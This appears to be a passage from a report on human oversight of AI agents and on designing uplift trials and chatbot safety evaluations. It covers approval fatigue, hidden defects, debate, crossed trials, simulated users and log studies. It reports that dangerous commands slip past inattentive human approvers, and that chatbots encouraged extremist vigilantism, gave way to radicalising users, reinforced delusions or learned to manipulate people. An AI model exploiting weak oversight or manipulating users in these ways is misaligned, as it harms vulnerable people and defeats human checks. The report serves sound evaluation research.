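Supervising an agent differs from checking its answers because the agent acts, and the person has to decide when to step in. A coding agent can ask permission before each command it runs. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading the requests.

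Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with an AI agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Attention probably declined, since testers were unlikely to forget within an afternoon what a dangerous command looks like. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. However, Anthropic was arguing for replacing most permission requests with that checker, and the testers had little to lose by approving the command because they were working in a throwaway environment.

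Nearly everyone fails here, as at the bottom of the Elo table, but not because the model is too capable for them to check. People do push back when the software asks for approval in a better way. When Claude presents whole plans for approval, users reject 39% of them.

Experienced users supervise AI agents differently from new users. According to the technology news site The Decoder, an Anthropic study from February 2026 found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have stopped approving each step and started watching for problems instead. The figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments, and people who found the agent unreliable may have stopped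 using it before they reached 750 sessions.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people notice an agent's mistakes. Thirty-six people who knew some Python supervised a coding agent on six short tasks each. The researchers warned everyone that the supplied tests covered only the basics. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code had a defect that those tests didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed one.

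In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some checking beyond the required tests. Only 35 of those cases produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and five times the participant misread it. One program ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, so the participant had to think of entering a charge with an equal refund, and then notice that the balance wasn't zero.

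A clearer display of an agent's work doesn't necessarily help people check it more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended in a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

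### Which skills help, and whether they last

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners at Python fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. This is the clearest evidence that the checker's skill is part of the risk, but the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the beginners' 16.7% is about two defects out of 12. Previous experience with AI agents made no difference. The defect itself mattered at least as much as the checker, since participants fixed the easiest defect 75% of the time and the hardest 8% of the time.

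A much larger analysis also points to knowledge of the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to rate users' expertise in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An accountant who had never used Python counted as an expert if they knew exactly which accounting rules a script had to enforce. Novices' sessions succeeded, with hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices still succeeded 4% of the time and experts 15%.

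Most of the benefit came from reaching the intermediate level, so an organisation might gain more from training its novices than from hiring specialists. The case for applying this to safety is weaker because the ratings of expertise partly reflected whether the user corrected Claude, so some of the link between expertise and recovering from errors is built into the ratings. Completing a task also doesn't show that the user would catch a harmful action, since an agent might take one and still produce a good result.

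A checker's skill can also change. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had done, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better aimed, though no more frequent. Some of the improvement may have come from suspicion, since a participant who has just failed a test expects another trap. Suspicion seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second group had just six people.

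People may get worse at checking models over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents weakens the skills that supervision requires. People who delegate a task get less practice at it, and newcomers may never learn it well enough to intervene. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes. This is a position paper that draws on other research, including decades of work on automation, and it doesn't measure how fast people lose these skills. If the argument is right, the model and its user aren't independent, because a better model leads people to delegate more, which over time makes them worse at checking it.

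### Where checkers stand, task by task

| Task | How much the checker's skill matters now |
|---|---|
| Approving an agent's commands one by one | Probably less than attention |
| Finding a hidden defect in a short program | A lot, though some defects escape almost everyone |
| Directing a coding agent through a project | A lot between novice and intermediate, little above that |
| Judging claims in an unfamiliar science | Less if two models debate the claim |
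| Judging open-ended research | Unclear, because experts disagree with one another |

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technical developments. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI adviser arguing for one answer didn't improve it. Combining several judges' answers in a weighted vote brought accuracy to 65.3%. Debate can evidently make up for some missing expertise, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

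Some AI judges were much more accurate than people even before a debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, AI judges with human-like personas were 78.5% accurate after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. On questions like these, an organisation might do better to have an AI judge check the model instead of a person.

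Research is harder to delegate to a model. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked leading models to compare pairs of experimental designs that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and their verdicts could change with the order of the two designs. They also favoured detailed, conventional designs, even when the details contained the flaw.

People and models may notice different errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed a human working with a team of AI agents on three experiments. The agents often traced faults through code and logs, while the human noticed results that made no physical sense. In two of the experiments, errors that the human spotted in others' work made up 18% of all corrections in each, close to the lead agent's 18% and 22%. In the other, the human's share was 8% and the lead agent's was 25%. These shares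 count only the errors that somebody found, so they don't measure how many the whole team missed.

Checking is hardest when a question has no agreed answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives an example from safety research, where someone must decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether the next model is scheming. Most oversight techniques split a large question into smaller ones and assume that a person can judge each of them correctly, but experts may disagree about some of the smaller questions too. Differences in skill between checkers could then matter little, even if the model is no better at the question than they are. Researchers couldn't settle this with a sandwiching experiment, because no experts could reliably grade the result.

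## Trials that vary both the model and the user

To find out whether a new model raises risk more for some people than for others, researchers have to vary both the model and the kind of user in one experiment. Most trials with people have varied only one. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial compared novices with and without AI, and METR's pilot compared two models but reported one average for all users. Statisticians have long known how to vary both, but such trials need many more people, and the people who matter most are often the hardest to recruit.

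### The person, the model and the pair

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend that every trial of harmful uplift have at least three conditions. Some people attempt a task with the tools they would have anyway, such as a search engine. Others attempt it with the model's help, and the model also attempts it alone. Two ratios then summarise the results:

U = score together / score of the person alone

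S = score together / the better of the two separate scores

U is the uplift ratio and S is the synergy ratio. Suppose, as an invented example, that people alone succeed 5% of the time, the model alone 40%, and people with the model 20%. Then U is 4 (20/5) and S is 0.5 (20/40). The model makes these people four times as likely to succeed, but they still do half as well as the model alone. A developer who published only U would hide how much of the model's ability these people failed to use. The model-alone condition is easy to add because it needs no participants.

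U is awkward for comparing kinds of user because it can't exceed 1 divided by the person's success rate without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues give a U of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety researcher. Someone who succeeds more than 20% of the time alone couldn't reach that, even if the model made them succeed every time. A regulator comparing novices with experts therefore needs their success rates with and without the model, as well as U.

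The evidence is limited. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks, and four of them don't disclose how many people took part. Five have uplift ratios, which range from 0.94 to 2.5.

### When nobody succeeds alone

If everyone without a model fails, calculating U requires dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the infinite result as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has made someone dangerous who wasn't before. They say it needs the closest scrutiny.

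That is reasonable if the person truly couldn't have done the task, but a small trial can't establish this. The smallest trial in their list had eight people in each condition. If one person in ten could do the task unaided, all eight would still fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and the flag would be due to chance. A safer method is to estimate the highest plausible unaided rate. When none of n people succeed, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n, or 6% for 50 people. If 20% succeed with the model, the trial then supports a U of at least about 3, before allowing for chance in the 20% as well.

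### Harmless stand-ins and forecasts

Researchers can't ask volunteers to carry out an attack, so they use harmless proxy tasks that should require similar abilities. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest choosing these tasks by describing each one with 18 numbers, for things like the expertise and materials it requires, and calculating how similar two tasks are. Researchers would then check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on another.

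Part of the standard they suggest for this check is low. It accepts a correlation of 0.25, and a proxy that only just met that would account for about 6% of the variation in uplift on the real task. In their worked example, a proxy has an 88% chance of meeting the standard, but they assumed the values behind that figure for illustration. Researchers also can't run the most dangerous tasks, so they would have to extrapolate from safer ones. To test the user-centred view, a proxy also has to preserve the differences between users. A harmless laboratory exercise may test a novice's manual skill well enough, but it doesn't test the ability to keep the work secret, and a practised criminal might be much better at that than a biology student.

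Human trials take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues also want to forecast uplift from benchmark scores:

predicted U = β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + ...

Researchers would estimate the weights from past trials and run a new trial only as a spot check or when the forecast crossed a limit. If this worked, they could again assess risk mostly with capability tests. But the nine listed uplift ratios come from several tasks and are far too few to estimate the weights. The equation also has no term for the user, so it predicts the same uplift for every user. Separate weights for novices and experts would fix that, but researchers could estimate them only from trials that included both groups.

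### Crossing models with users

In one of the listed evaluations, Anthropic found uplift ratios of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4, 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on a planning task, though only the first was statistically significant. These ratios rank the three models for the people who took part. To learn whether other people would get the same ranking, researchers could use a crossed design, in which they recruit several kinds of user and randomly assign the people of each kind to different models.

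With two models and two kinds of user, the usual analysis is a regression:

success rate = β₀ + β₁ × model + β₂ × expert + β₃ × model × expert

Here "model" is 0 for the older model and 1 for the newer one, and "expert" is 0 for novices and 1 for experts. The last term is the model-by-user interaction.

| Invented example | Older model | Newer model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
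| Experts | 40% | 45% | 5 points |

In this example, β₀ and β₁ are both 10, and β₂ is 30. The value of β₃ is −5 because the newer model helps experts by 5 points less than it helps novices. Ratios would give a different answer, so researchers should choose the scale in advance. β₁ is the newer model's effect for novices only, but it is easy to misread as the average effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman recommends coding each variable as −0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0 and 1, which makes β₁ the average gain, 7.5 points, and leaves β₃ unchanged.

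The same regression can show whether the models' risk ranking differs between novices and experts. If the outcome is harm, the newer model changes novices' risk by β₁ and experts' risk by β₁ + β₃. The ranking reverses when these two changes have opposite signs.

Researchers can randomly assign training but not expertise, so a difference between experts and novices might come from age or schooling. The number of groups also grows quickly. Three models and a no-AI condition, crossed with four kinds of user, make 16 groups and nine interaction terms. A trial of 400 people would have 25 in each group.

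### Four or sixteen times as many people

Even the simplest crossed trial has to be large. Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why. Suppose N people take part, half of them with each model, and half of each kind. The average effect of the model is a comparison between two groups of N/2. If individual results have a standard deviation of σ, its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

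√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

Estimating the interaction means comparing four groups of N/4 people, which gives a standard error of 4σ/√N, twice that of the average effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times the sample. Detecting an interaction half as large takes sixteen times the sample.

The table starts from a trial that needs 400 people to detect an average effect of 20 points.

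| Effect in one group | Effect in the other | Interaction | People needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 0 points | 40 points | 400 |
| 30 points | 10 points | 20 points | 1,600 |
| 25 points | 15 points | 10 points | 6,400 |

In *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, the required sample size also quadruples each time the interaction halves, from 664 to 2,656 to 10,624.

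Running the small trial anyway is a bad idea. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. When it does detect one, the estimate will be more than three times too large on average. Psychologists have often run studies too small to detect interactions reliably. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 recent studies in influential journals and found that their median chance of detecting an interaction of typical size was 18%.

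The first row of the table is more encouraging for the user-centred view. If a model helps one kind of user a lot and another not at all, a trial of ordinary size can detect the difference. A reversal, where the effects on two groups point in opposite directions, also produces a large interaction. But to prove a reversal, a trial must establish the effect in each group separately, with only half the people in each. If the effects were 20 points in one direction for novices and 20 in the other for experts, 800 people would give an 80% chance of detecting each effect and about a 64% chance of detecting both. So trials without enormous samples could find the differences that would most change a developer's decision, but they may miss modest ones.

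Current trials fall short even of the smaller figures. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The median study they discussed had 110 participants, and only three studies had more than 1,000.

### One scale for people and tasks

Researchers can learn more from each participant by giving everyone many problems and using item response models, which place participants' ability and problem difficulty on one scale. Someone who solves three hard problems then gets more credit than someone who solves three easy ones, and participants don't all need the same problems.

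Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, applied this to 667 people and 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The data came from an earlier experiment in which people answered questions alone and then with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, assigned at random. With σ the S-shaped curve used earlier, their model is, in slightly simplified notation:

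alone: P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

with AI: P(correct) = σ(κ + h − b′)

θ is the person's ability when working alone and b is the question's difficulty. κ is the person's ability to work with AI, h is what the particular AI model contributes, and b′ is how hard the question is for people who have AI. In a trial where people used several models, researchers could add a further term, δ, for how well a particular person and model suit each other. Riedl and Weidmann couldn't estimate δ because each of their participants used only one.

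Working alone, GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, people 55.5% and Llama 39%. People working with either model did better than people alone or that model alone, so S was above 1, unlike in most of the biology tasks. The 32-point gap between the two models shrank to about six points when people used them. Anyone who judged the models by their solo scores would have greatly overestimated how much the choice between them mattered to these users.

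The results for different users are mixed. Riedl and Weidmann found no sign that either AI model was better suited to people of high or low solo ability, which supports using a single score per model. But most people had answered only three questions alone, which is a rough measure of ability. Skill at working with AI was only moderately correlated with skill at working alone (0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone). People who were better at working with AI benefited more on the questions that the AI was good at, so this skill did interact with the AI's capability. Including such interactions improved the statistical model's predictions only modestly, by an amount barely larger than its standard error.

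If that finding holds up, a trial that sorts users only into novices and experts could miss the trait that matters. One candidate is the habit of working out what the AI knows and needs to be told. Riedl and Weidmann found that people whose messages showed more of this habit did better with AI, but not measurably better alone. They scored the habit from the same conversations in which people used the AI, and acknowledge that they can't show it caused the better results.

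### Rules for running a trial

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines, drawn largely from medicine, psychology and economics. Several apply directly to comparisons between users. Researchers should measure people's expertise and experience with AI before assigning them to conditions, then randomise within each level so that every condition has a similar mix. They should also specify in advance which subgroups they will compare. With four unplanned comparisons at the usual 5% level, there is about a 19% chance that at least one will look significant when no difference exists.

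The guidelines also call for testing the interaction directly rather than testing each subgroup separately. Suppose a model helps novices by 12 points and experts by 8, each with a margin of error of 10. Only the novices' gain is statistically significant, but the difference between the two gains is 4 points, with a margin of error of about 14, which is too uncertain to establish that the model helps novices more than experts.

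The guidelines say that testing an interaction takes about four times as many people as testing a main effect, which is true only if the two effects are the same size. They also recommend requiring a p-value below 0.005 for new claims, instead of the usual 0.05. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the 0.05 threshold but want a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. If a trial needs 400 people with the 0.05 threshold and the conventional 80% chance of detection, the stricter p-value raises that number to about 680, and the 95% chance of detection raises it to about 660. Doing both raises it to about 1,010, and testing an interaction half the size of the main effect would then take roughly 16,000 people. Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument for decisions about releasing a model. The stricter p-value suits general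 scientific claims, such as a claim that experts gain less from AI than novices do.

Control groups are a particular problem in AI trials because people can secretly use a chatbot. If a fifth of the control group did, a true benefit of 10 points would look like 8. Cheating can also make an interaction appear where none exists. If 40% of the experts in the control group used AI and none of the novices did, the same benefit of 10 points would look like 6 for experts and 10 for novices. The guidelines recommend logging what people use, and some of the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed offer an amnesty afterwards to participants who admit breaking the rules. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, adds that search engines now include AI, so even a control group that follows the rules may get some help from it.

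The guidelines have had no pilot test, and nobody has yet shown that trials which follow them are better.

### Deciding what counts as uplift

After a trial, a developer still has to decide whether the results are bad enough to act on. In an Amazon study of attack planning, Gupta and colleagues used a method called threshold exceedance, which sets in advance who may take part, which parts of an attack the study covers, and how much improvement counts.

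For the biological tasks, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science but couldn't have finished a degree in one. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, and 527 took part. The improvement counted as material only if, on the same measure, it was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons and equaled at least 10% of the measure's scale. Both conditions had to hold for people who planned with the model from the start and for people who used it to revise a plan. The improvement was material only for radiological attacks. Amazon then retrained the model, updated its filters and found on retesting that the improvement was no longer material.

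A rule with so many conditions will seldom produce a false alarm, but it can miss real risks. A model that raised novices' estimated chance of success from 1% to 9% would fail the 10% test, although its uplift ratio would be 9. A model that raised the chance from 50% to 65% would pass, with a ratio of only 1.3. The two frameworks could therefore differ on which of these models is dangerous. The design also included no group that revised its plans without a model. The people who revised with one had a second day to work on their plans, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra day.

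To look for an interaction, researchers could add groups of participants below the floor and above the ceiling. Grading would be the main expense. Each area had about 180 plans, and experts graded each plan four to six times, so each added group of the same size would require roughly 700 to 1,100 more gradings per area.

### Too expensive and too slow

The sixteenfold rule is an argument against crossed trials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and argues that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power at all, but should describe in detail how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions are valuable, and the later study of the novices' notebooks revealed more about why the models had failed them than the success rates could. But a description of a few people can't establish that a model helps one kind of user more than another,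 and developers do make yes-or-no decisions about safeguards.

Researchers can avoid some of the cost of these trials. Each participant can use both models, in random order and on different tasks, so that researchers compare people with themselves. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* reports that such a design raised statistical power by 75% with no more participants. The design works less well if people carry over what they learned from one model to the other. Researchers can also compare complete beginners with specialists, because the interaction is likely to be largest at these extremes. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues points out that companies already often release products in stages. If early access to a new model depends on chance or server capacity, a staged release can serve as a very large experiment, though it is better suited to studying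 ordinary users than attackers.

The time a trial takes is harder to fix, and a developer may replace the model before the trial ends. The model can also change during the trial. One practitioner found that a model had begun refusing more requests partway through the planning of a study. Developers could solve this part of the problem by keeping a fixed version available to researchers. Reviewers may also ask about a newer model, but another practitioner said that a trial is "not a static benchmark that you can just rerun."

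Item response models help a little here, because once researchers know how hard a set of tasks is for people alone, they can reuse those tasks and estimates with the next model. They would still need new participants of each kind to find out whether the new model helped some more than others. Findings about users may also last longer than findings about models, but not indefinitely. Newer models seem to handle badly written prompts better, so a trial from 2025 could overstate how much prompting skill matters now.

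### The people a trial can't recruit

These problems are least serious when the user's job is to oversee the model. Companies can recruit the engineers who already review the AI's work, plant errors that do no harm if missed, and randomly assign which model each engineer reviews and what training they get.

In misuse trials, the volunteers are law-abiding people pretending to be attackers. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant about a page on an invented attacker's life and motives, which may help participants take an attacker's perspective but can't give them a real attacker's persistence. Researchers can match skill more closely than motive, and they can pay participants for success and give them more time. The results then indicate what a person with that skill could do if they tried, which is much of what is needed to assess a capability threshold, but they reveal little about how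 many people would try. Safety concerns also limit what researchers can publish and share. The guidelines suggest offering the control group access to the AI afterwards, which is fair in a trial of office software but would be reckless in a weapons study with an unfiltered model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes review such trials in advance and keep their plans in a secure registry.

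People in crisis are the hardest group to study ethically. Researchers can compare a current chatbot with a version they expect to be safer, under clinical supervision and with rules for stopping early. They can also start with people who have mild symptoms and see whether the difference between models grows with severity. Extending that trend to someone in a psychotic episode would still be a guess, because a small, steady effect among people with mild symptoms may become much larger, or reverse, when someone can no longer tell that the chatbot is wrong.

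## Simulated users, real conversations and the reporting of results

Evaluators can use a language model to simulate people they couldn't recruit for a trial. No one is hurt if a chatbot encourages a simulated person's delusion, and the same simulated person can talk to every chatbot on the market. Evaluators can therefore cover many more kinds of user than they could with volunteers. But because simulated users can't be harmed, these tests measure only how a chatbot behaves, and evaluators have to infer the harm it would do to real people.

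### Building a simulated user

The evaluator starts with a profile, a description of the simulated user's circumstances, beliefs and aims. Either the evaluator or the model playing the user (the simulator) writes an opening message, and the simulator and the chatbot then take turns. The simulator receives the profile and the conversation so far, while the chatbot receives only the conversation, as it would with a stranger. After a set number of exchanges, a judge (a person or a third model) scores the transcript against a list of criteria. Because a model's replies vary from run to run, the evaluator runs each profile several times and averages the scores for each type of user.

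The choice of profiles affects what the average means. The company Vetto tested chatbots on politics with 54 invented people, six for each combination of three economic and three social positions. This balance keeps one political camp from dominating the results, but it also gives each combination a ninth of the weight, which probably matches no real electorate. To estimate how a chatbot treats people in a particular country, researchers would have to weight each combination by its share of the chatbot's users there.

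Replaying text that real people wrote takes fewer resources. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (Chia, Wong and Pan, 2026) used 112 conversations of 20 turns, in which each turn was one sentence from a message somebody had written. Every model gets the same input, which makes comparison easy. But the person in a replay never responds to the chatbot, so this method can't detect a spiral in which each side makes the other worse.

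### Testing for radicalisation

Tests of terrorism risk have mostly checked whether a model would help someone plan an attack. A benchmark from Tech Against Terrorism (2026) used simple one-off questions, which an evaluator can ask without simulating a user. Many models gave meaningful help towards making a bomb or planning a mass-casualty attack.

The Christchurch Call Foundation wanted to study an earlier stage, when a person's wish to do harm is still forming. The foundation grew out of an agreement between governments and technology companies after a terrorist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. Its benchmark, Elevate, which it built with Digital Public Square, tests 11 chatbots. According to Windeler and Rice's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, the two organisations based the opening messages on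 open-source research into what people vulnerable to radicalisation might write. A panel that included practitioners who work with people leaving violent extremism then checked the messages for realism.

In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026), the foundation's Mackenzie Rice explains that Elevate has two kinds of scenario. In "exploration" scenarios the user mainly wants information, and the chatbot has to recognise when to refuse or answer only in part. In "expression" scenarios the user brings a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid escalating it. A chatbot that is good at refusing could still escalate a grievance, because an angry person may never ask for anything it would refuse.

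A gap between a chatbot's two scores wouldn't prove that it treats angry users worse than curious ones, since the scores measure different skills. To isolate the effect of the user, an evaluator would keep the request and the criteria the same and change only the user's profile. The audit in *Nature Medicine* did roughly this by giving healthy simulated adults the same six aims as the ill ones.

A chatbot fails an Elevate conversation if most of the judges fail it. Rice told Jankowicz that the foundation didn't require unanimity because people disagree about where harm begins at this early stage, and its own human evaluators disagreed too. The rule matters a great deal in borderline cases. Suppose three judges decide independently and each has a 40% chance of failing a conversation. A majority will fail it 35% of the time, but all three will fail it only 6% of the time. If each judge has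 a 90% chance of failing it, the figures are 97% and 73%. Readers can't see the effect of this rule from the final failure rate alone, so a benchmark should also publish how the judges split.

Another test in the same field, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), examined ten chatbots and companions with invented users at three phases of radicalisation. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, an account of the research, reports 180 tests and 1,800 pairs of prompts and replies, which leaves few tests for each chatbot at each phase. In one test, a chatbot called Arya told a user who feared crime by migrants to buy guns and form a patrol of "trusted White men". In another, the companion chatbot Nomi gradually conceded points over ten exchanges and finally said it would no longer defend feminism.

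These examples show that such replies happen. They are less useful for comparing types of user, because 180 tests spread evenly over ten chatbots and three phases give only six tests per combination. A chatbot that behaved well in all six could still behave badly in up to 39% of such conversations (1 − 0.05^(1/6), at 95% confidence).

### Whether simulated users behave like people

Researchers can check a simulation by having real people do the same tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) did this with τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent serves customers under a company's rules. It compared 451 people on 165 tasks with 31 language models playing the customer. The models were too cooperative and wrote too much alike. They seldom showed the vagueness or frustration of real customers, so the agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people.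 More capable models weren't necessarily more realistic customers.

The errors also differ between groups. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American English and Indian English. Simulated users may therefore be least reliable for the groups of most interest when testing which groups a model serves badly. In the same study, changing only the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

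Some comparisons survive these errors better than others. Suppose that a test of model c with user type u measures the true risk plus an error that depends only on the user:

measured risk = r(c, u) + e(u)

Subtracting one model's result from another's for the same type of user cancels e(u). The test then gives the right difference between the models and the right interaction on the additive scale, although its estimate of how much riskier one group of users is than another may be badly wrong. But the simulator also responds to what the chatbot writes. If it gives in to a polite refusal when a real person would have persisted, models that refuse politely will look safer than they are, and subtraction will not remove that error.

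It is hard to know whether safety tests overstate or understate risk. The overly cooperative customers made agents look better, while the deliberately provocative patients in the *Nature Medicine* audit probably made chatbots look worse.

Long relationships are also hard to simulate. Chia and colleagues point out that a real harmful relationship with a chatbot may take months to develop, and that simulating this would take prohibitive resources. They instead altered models internally so that the models showed harmful traits from the start. These altered models are useful for testing safeguards, but not for estimating how often an unaltered model would reach the same state after months with a lonely user.

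The chatbot in a test can also differ from the one people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns, some through the programming interface that researchers normally use and some through the chat product. The results differed greatly between the interface and the product. In the chat product, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and did less to escalate conversations or reinforce delusions. Making a simulated user more realistic does not correct for testing the wrong version of the chatbot.

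### Judges who misread the conversation

Evaluators with thousands of transcripts usually need a model to judge them. They can check the model's scores on a sample against experts' scores, which Windeler and Rice planned to use as the standard for Elevate. Experts are an imperfect standard too, since the doctors in the *Nature Medicine* audit often disagreed with one another.

A judge's mistakes distort comparisons between groups in a predictable way. If a judge flags a share s of the truly harmful conversations and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then a true rate p appears as

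measured rate = f + (s − f) × p

Suppose s is 80% and f is 5%. If the chatbot behaves harmfully in 2% of conversations with most users and 10% with vulnerable ones, the judge will flag 6.5% and 12.5% of those conversations. Vulnerable users face five times the risk, but the judge's results make it look less than twice as high. An evaluator who has estimated s and f from experts' ratings can reverse the formula and recover the true rates.

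The opposite error arises if the judge wrongly flags more conversations when the profile mentions that the user is ill. Suppose it flags 12% of the harmless conversations with vulnerable users but only 5% of those with other users. If the true rate of harmful conversations is 2% in both groups, the measured rates will be 13.4% and 6.5%, and the chatbot will seem to harm vulnerable users about twice as often as others when it treats both groups alike. A single agreement figure for the whole test would not reveal this, so evaluators need to compare the judge's ratings with experts' ratings separately for each group. They could also have the judge score some transcripts without the profile.

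Judges may also miss what a particular user needs. Ding and Tan's *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a beginner who can't get a program to play a sound and doesn't understand the first explanation. One model repeats the general principle about variable names, and the other tells the beginner which line to find and what to compare. Both replies are correct, and Ding and Tan argue that a model judge may rate them equally. They offer no data on how often this happens, but the problem is plausible wherever the criteria cover accuracy but not the user's needs.

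### Studying real conversations

AI companies have records of how real people use their products, including people in crisis. They can study these records less intrusively by having a model read them. The model rates or summarises each conversation, leaving out anything that identifies the user, and researchers see only totals and descriptions of groups large enough to hide any one person.

Anthropic used such a method for *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The researchers looked for "disempowerment", in which a conversation could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really theirs, or taking actions that don't fit their values. A model rated how serious the potential for each was.

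| Severe potential for | Frequency in conversations |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | about 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | about 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day (an invented figure) would have about 77,000 a day of the kind in the first row. The rates were much higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. They were also higher when the user showed signs of being vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. Users tended to rate the potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others. The models studied by Williams and colleagues learned to manipulate people from this kind of feedback.

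Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 conversation in 300. This figure and the table aren't enough to work out the risk to vulnerable users, because they don't show how often severe vulnerability and severely distorted beliefs occurred together. If every conversation with severely distorted beliefs involved a severely vulnerable user, the rate among such users would be 23% (300/1,300). If vulnerability made no difference, it would be 0.08%. Finding the actual rate requires a table that breaks down the model's behaviour by the user's situation, which companies rarely publish.

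Even a table that crossed the user's state with the chatbot's effect would need careful reading. Raters judge both from the same transcript, so a rater who misreads one may misread the other. People with little trust in Claude may also use it differently or not at all, so the users who appear attached to it aren't a random sample.

The larger gap is that logs end when the conversation does. The study measured mostly the *potential* for harm. A person who gets a chatbot to draft an angry message to their partner might send it or delete it, and might have sent a worse one without help. Logs seldom record whether the person sent the message, and they contain no comparison group of similar people who did not use the chatbot. To link conversations with outcomes, a company could ask consenting users follow-up questions, or release a new model to a random half of its users and compare later conversations.

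Logs and simulations are most useful together, because average risk depends on both a chatbot's conduct with each type of user, r(c, u), and how common each type is, w(u). Simulations can estimate r(c, u), including for types of user too rare to study otherwise. Logs can estimate w(u) and supply realistic opening messages for the simulations.

### Naming the level of the evidence

Readers often conclude more from a test result than it supports. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels at which evidence can be collected, and want anyone who says that a system is aligned to name the level they used.

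| Level | What the evidence is about |
|---|---|
| Model | How developers trained it |
| Response | What it writes when given fixed inputs |
| Interaction | How it behaves over a conversation |
| Deployment | How the whole system works for its users, with their tasks and oversight |

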